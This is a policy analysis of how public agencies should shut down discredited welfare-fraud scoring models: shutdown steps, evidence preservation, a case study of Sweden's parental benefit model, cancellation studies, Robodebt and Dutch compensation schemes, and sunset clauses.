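A model can keep affecting people after an agency stops running it. Other offices may hold copies of its scores, and claimants may still be waiting for money or repaying debts because the model flagged them. A full shutdown has nine steps, and their order matters because some steps destroy what is needed for others.

1. Decide who can order the shutdown.
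2. List every system and office that reads the score.
3. Choose what will replace the model.
4. Stop new flags.
5. Freeze the cases already waiting.
6. Preserve the evidence.
7. Find the people affected.
8. Reverse wrong decisions and repay the money.
9. Delete or archive what remains.

### Stopping the flags

An agency can decide who may stop and restart a model long before it needs to do either. One named official should be able to stop the model without asking the unit that runs it or the office that counts its savings. Restarting it should take more signatures than stopping it, because a mistaken restart exposes people to a faulty model again, while a mistaken stop usually means the agency misses some overpayments.

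The model's record should list the people and programs that use its score. Engineers can check this list by switching the model off in a copy of the system, which will also show how other programs handle a missing score. One program may treat the blank as zero and approve every claim, while another may treat it as an error and hold every payment.

Random checks are the easiest replacement to defend. Suppose 50,000 claims arrive each month, 3 per cent of them are wrong, and caseworkers can check 1,000. If 9 per cent of the model's flags are right, caseworkers find 90 wrong claims a month by checking flagged claims, but only 30 by checking at random. With an average overpayment of €700, switching to random checks costs €42,000 a month. The official can use this figure to judge how long to rely on random checks while staff look for something better. Simple rules may find more errors than random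 checks, but the agency has to test them like any other selection tool.

Returning decisions to caseworkers can also bring back the bias that the model learned from them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that used its past admissions decisions in the 1980s to build a program for sorting applications. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so before it, and switching it off would not have changed how the staff chose.

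When the agency switches the model off, some flagged claims will still be in the queue. To freeze these cases, the agency should pause any action against the claimants and keep paying them. If 600 claims are waiting and nobody has opened 500 of them, the agency can release those 500 at once, since its only evidence against them is the model's score. In the other 100, a caseworker may already have found a payslip that contradicts the claim. That evidence is still valid, but the agency should tell the claimant that a withdrawn model prompted the check.

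### Keeping the proof and removing the scores

If an agency deletes a discredited model's data before repairing the model's decisions, it destroys the proof of who was affected. The agency may still want to delete everything, and data protection law does bar it from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

Suppose the agency demanded repayments from 400,000 people over six years, and the model had flagged 40,000 of them. If the agency still has the flags, it can recheck those 40,000 files in 30,000 hours, at 45 minutes each. Without the flags, it must either recheck all 400,000 files, which takes 300,000 hours, or wait for people to come forward, and most of them never knew about the model.

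Sweden's Public Employment Service used an automated system that wrongly denied people benefits. Its officials concluded that 10 to 15 per cent of the system's decisions were probably wrong. Wills reported in *Sweden* that it was unclear whether the service could identify and correct the wrong decisions.

The agency should keep the model file, the threshold, the inputs the model used for each person, and each person's score and outcome. Engineers should copy all of this on the day the model stops, before the next overnight run overwrites any of it.

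Old scores left in the live system can still affect decisions after the model is switched off. A caseworker who opens a file next year and sees a score of 0.91 may trust the claimant less. An analyst building the next model may find "previously flagged" a useful input, and so carry the old model's errors into the new one. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) warns that an abandoned algorithm can keep its influence through the infrastructure and working habits that people built around it.

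The agency can avoid both problems by moving the evidence to a sealed archive that only auditors, courts and the staff repairing decisions can open. It then erases the scores from the live database and has every office that received copies confirm in writing that it has erased them. The archive needs its own deletion date, after the last possible appeal or compensation claim.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

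Försäkringskassan, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, had used machine learning to look for benefit fraud since at least 2013. One model scored applications for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The agency had automated the processing of this benefit in 2005, before any other benefit, according to its *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026).

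The people with the highest scores went straight to a department that handles suspected crime. Its investigators can search social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). Payments could be delayed in the meantime.

In 2016 Sweden's Integrity Committee described the agency's practice as "citizen profiling". In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model as then designed did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding and questioned the analysis. In 2020 the agency's data protection officer warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people.

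Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet began asking for documents in October 2021. The agency refused nearly every request for three years (Lighthouse Reports, 2024). As a test, the journalists asked for figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too. They finally got data from the inspectorate, which had kept the dataset it used for its 2018 report.

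The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, so the journalists could compare the model's selections with a random sample. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' results as multiples of the comparison group's figure.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of selection | Chance of a wrong flag if the application was correct | Share of flags that were right |
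|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | Degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | Income above it | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The result for women is the clearest sign of a fault. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and its flags on them were slightly less reliable. The agency could defend the model by noting that its flags were right more often for the other three groups than for the comparison group. But honest applicants in those three groups still faced at least twice the risk of a wrong flag.

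That risk was small for any one person, because the model selected only about one in 190 of the 977,730 applicants. The journalists never saw the model, so they could not explain the differences, and the pattern may have changed after 2017.

The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the flagged cases is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so the model could flag almost seven women for every two men and still pass this step. The model passed the whole test when the journalists applied it to the 2017 data.

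The agency did not dispute the journalists' calculations. According to Computer Weekly, Anders Viseth, its head of analytics, told them, "The selections we make, we do not consider them to be a disadvantage." He argued that a human investigator always makes the final decision, which is a weak answer for a parent whose payment is delayed during the investigation. The agency also said that its models were more accurate than random selection and complied with Swedish law, and that disclosing details would help people evade detection.

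### Withdrawal and the end of the inquiry

In May 2025 the agency was still using risk profiles, although Försäkringskassan (2025) described its use of machine learning to build them as limited. In June Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the agency selected parental benefit claims for checks and whether this complied with data protection law. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back.

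IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 because, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the processing it meant to examine had stopped. The decision contains no finding on whether the model had been legal.

The agency gave a different reason for withdrawing the model. A spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that the agency wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency now also received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

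The AI Act's duties for old high-risk systems were still years away, but its ban on some forms of social scoring already applied. In March 2026 the agency reported that this ban limits the data it can use in risk profiles, so the ban may have influenced the withdrawal.

There is a reasonable case for closing the inquiry. The agency had kept the model for seven years after the inspectorate's finding, but withdrew it within about two months of IMY's first questions. Closing the inquiry frees a regulator with few staff to turn to systems that are still running. Måns Lysén, a lawyer at IMY, said that any risks had ended when the agency stopped using the model.

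Switching the model off ended its effects on future applicants, but a mother whom investigators questioned in 2019 may still not know that a score prompted the questions. She also has no ruling to rely on if she seeks compensation. The agency did not promise never to use the model again.

A ruling could also have guided the agency's other selection tools. IMY's decision does not cover the profile that Försäkringskassan reports using to compare sickness benefit with employers' pay records, or the one it is piloting, which is aimed at the 8 per cent it believes are behind 80 per cent of deliberate wrong payments.

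Other checks on the agency are weak. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they rarely base their preventive work on an analysis of discrimination risks in their own decisions. The Equality Ombudsman works mainly from individual complaints, and people can't easily complain about a score they have never seen.

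The Dutch data protection authority, which applies the same EU regulation, ruled on the nationality indicator and the fraud list after the tax administration had stopped using them. IMY could have done the same. If it lacked the staff, it could at least have asked the agency to preserve the evidence and give notice before using a similar model. Closing such cases without conditions lets agencies avoid a ruling by switching the model off.

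### Why agencies cancel systems

Few cancellations are as well documented as Sweden's, but two studies have looked for patterns. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated government systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 33 were in North America, 10 in the UK, 11 in the rest of Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Thirty-two were used in policing and law, and 12 in welfare benefits.

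Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums that officials imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Agencies cancelled three of the other 43 systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. Amsterdam's decision to drop its welfare model after a pilot was therefore fairly unusual, though systems that end early attract less publicity.

The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each cancellation, so the counts overlap.

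| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

In the study, doubts about whether a system worked appear more than twice as often as official concern about privacy or fairness. A critic inside an agency may therefore be more persuasive with evidence of low precision than with evidence of bias. The study probably overstates the influence of the press, because the researchers found cases through experts, news reports and public documents. They would have missed models that agencies retired quietly.

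Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business. In 24 of them, the owner abandoned the algorithm in at least one place, usually by choice. Cases decided by courts or regulators took much longer, often years. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's care, their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

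Owners rarely explained their decisions in public, and the explanations they did give may be incomplete. Two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child welfare tool it had used for four years. But according to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022), a spokesman said the tool was no longer necessary because it didn't fit the state's current screening process.

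Most owners that abandoned an algorithm already in use did not review its past decisions, as far as Johnson and colleagues could tell from public sources. In one exception, UK exam boards withdrew every grade that an algorithm had set in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. Most owners also appear to have paid no compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

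### Refunding everyone or reviewing each case

An agency that wants to repair its decisions can either reverse all of them, as the exam boards did, or review them one by one. Suppose it demanded an average of €700 each from 10,000 flagged people, and each review costs €100. If 15 per cent of the demands were wrong, reviewing every case and refunding the wrong ones would cost about €2 million, compared with €7 million for refunding everyone. If 90 per cent were wrong, the reviews and refunds would cost €7.3 million, so refunding everyone would be cheaper.

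The two methods cost the same when about 86 per cent of the demands are wrong. Reviews also keep people waiting, so an agency has good reason to refund everyone even when the error rate is somewhat lower. It can estimate the rate by rechecking a few hundred randomly chosen cases.

Australia refunded Robodebt payments in bulk. Income averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt whatever the person had really earned, so officials did not have to reconstruct each person's income. In the Netherlands, different parts of the system had harmed families in different ways, and the government chose a flat payment followed by individual reviews.

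| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sums first sought | About A$1.76 billion | No reliable national total; some demands exceeded €100,000 |
| People | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Nearly 70,000 applicants, of whom the government had recognised over 40,000 as victims by 2025 |
| Basic remedy | Refund of the money collected | €30,000 for each recognised parent |
| Start of the main scheme | July 2020, eight months after averaging stopped | Flat payment announced in December 2020 |
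| Cost | About A$1.3 billion in refunds and agreed compensation | More than €5 billion set aside |
| Position in 2025 | Second settlement agreed in September, subject to court approval | Many families still waiting for decisions on further losses |

The Australian government had collected about A$751 million of the unlawful debts by the Federal Court's count, slightly more than the usually cited A$721 million. It refunded that money and cancelled the debts it had not yet collected. A class action settlement added A$112 million, or about A$260 a person before legal costs. After the Royal Commission revealed more about what officials had known, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Altogether it has agreed to pay nearly A$1.80 for every dollar it collected.

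The Dutch payment of €30,000 more than covers a wrongful demand for €12,000. But it is less than a quarter of the €125,000 that the tax administration demanded from Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, and someone who lost a home or a job may have lost far more than the original demand. Flat payments to 40,000 parents would cost €1.2 billion, so most of the Dutch budget is for other things, such as paying off debts and compensating further losses.

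The Dutch scheme is more generous to each person but much slower. Parents had to apply, and officials then had to reconstruct each case from old, incomplete files. Better records would have shortened that work, but they could not have shown what a lost home was worth to a family.

### Giving a model an end date

A sunset clause ends a model's use on a fixed date unless someone with authority renews it. Officials who want to keep the model have to justify it at regular intervals, even if nobody has complained. Little direct evidence exists on how well these clauses work for models, but the Swedish case suggests what a sunset clause might have changed.

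If a three-year clause had applied from 2013, the agency would have needed renewals in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Those dates fall close to the Integrity Committee's criticism, the inspectorate's finding and the data protection officer's warning. To keep the model, an official would have had to answer each of these concerns.

The agency might still have renewed it every time, since it rejected the inspectorate's analysis and designed a fairness test that the model could pass. Someone outside the unit that runs the model should therefore decide on renewal, using limits on error and disparity that the agency set at the start. The American order to stop non-compliant uses by April 2026 worked much like a sunset date, and many agencies met it by filling in forms about their own systems.

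Automatic expiry is reasonably safe for a model that only selects claims for checking, but dangerous for a program that calculates pensions. If the replacement is late, officials have to extend the old program whatever its faults, and after several extensions nobody will take the expiry date seriously. A compulsory outside review on a fixed date suits such a program better.

The expiry clause should cover the task, such as selecting parental benefit claims, rather than a particular version of the model. Otherwise an agency could postpone the end date with each update. Engineers should also put the end date into the overnight schedule, so the model stops automatically unless someone enters a renewal.
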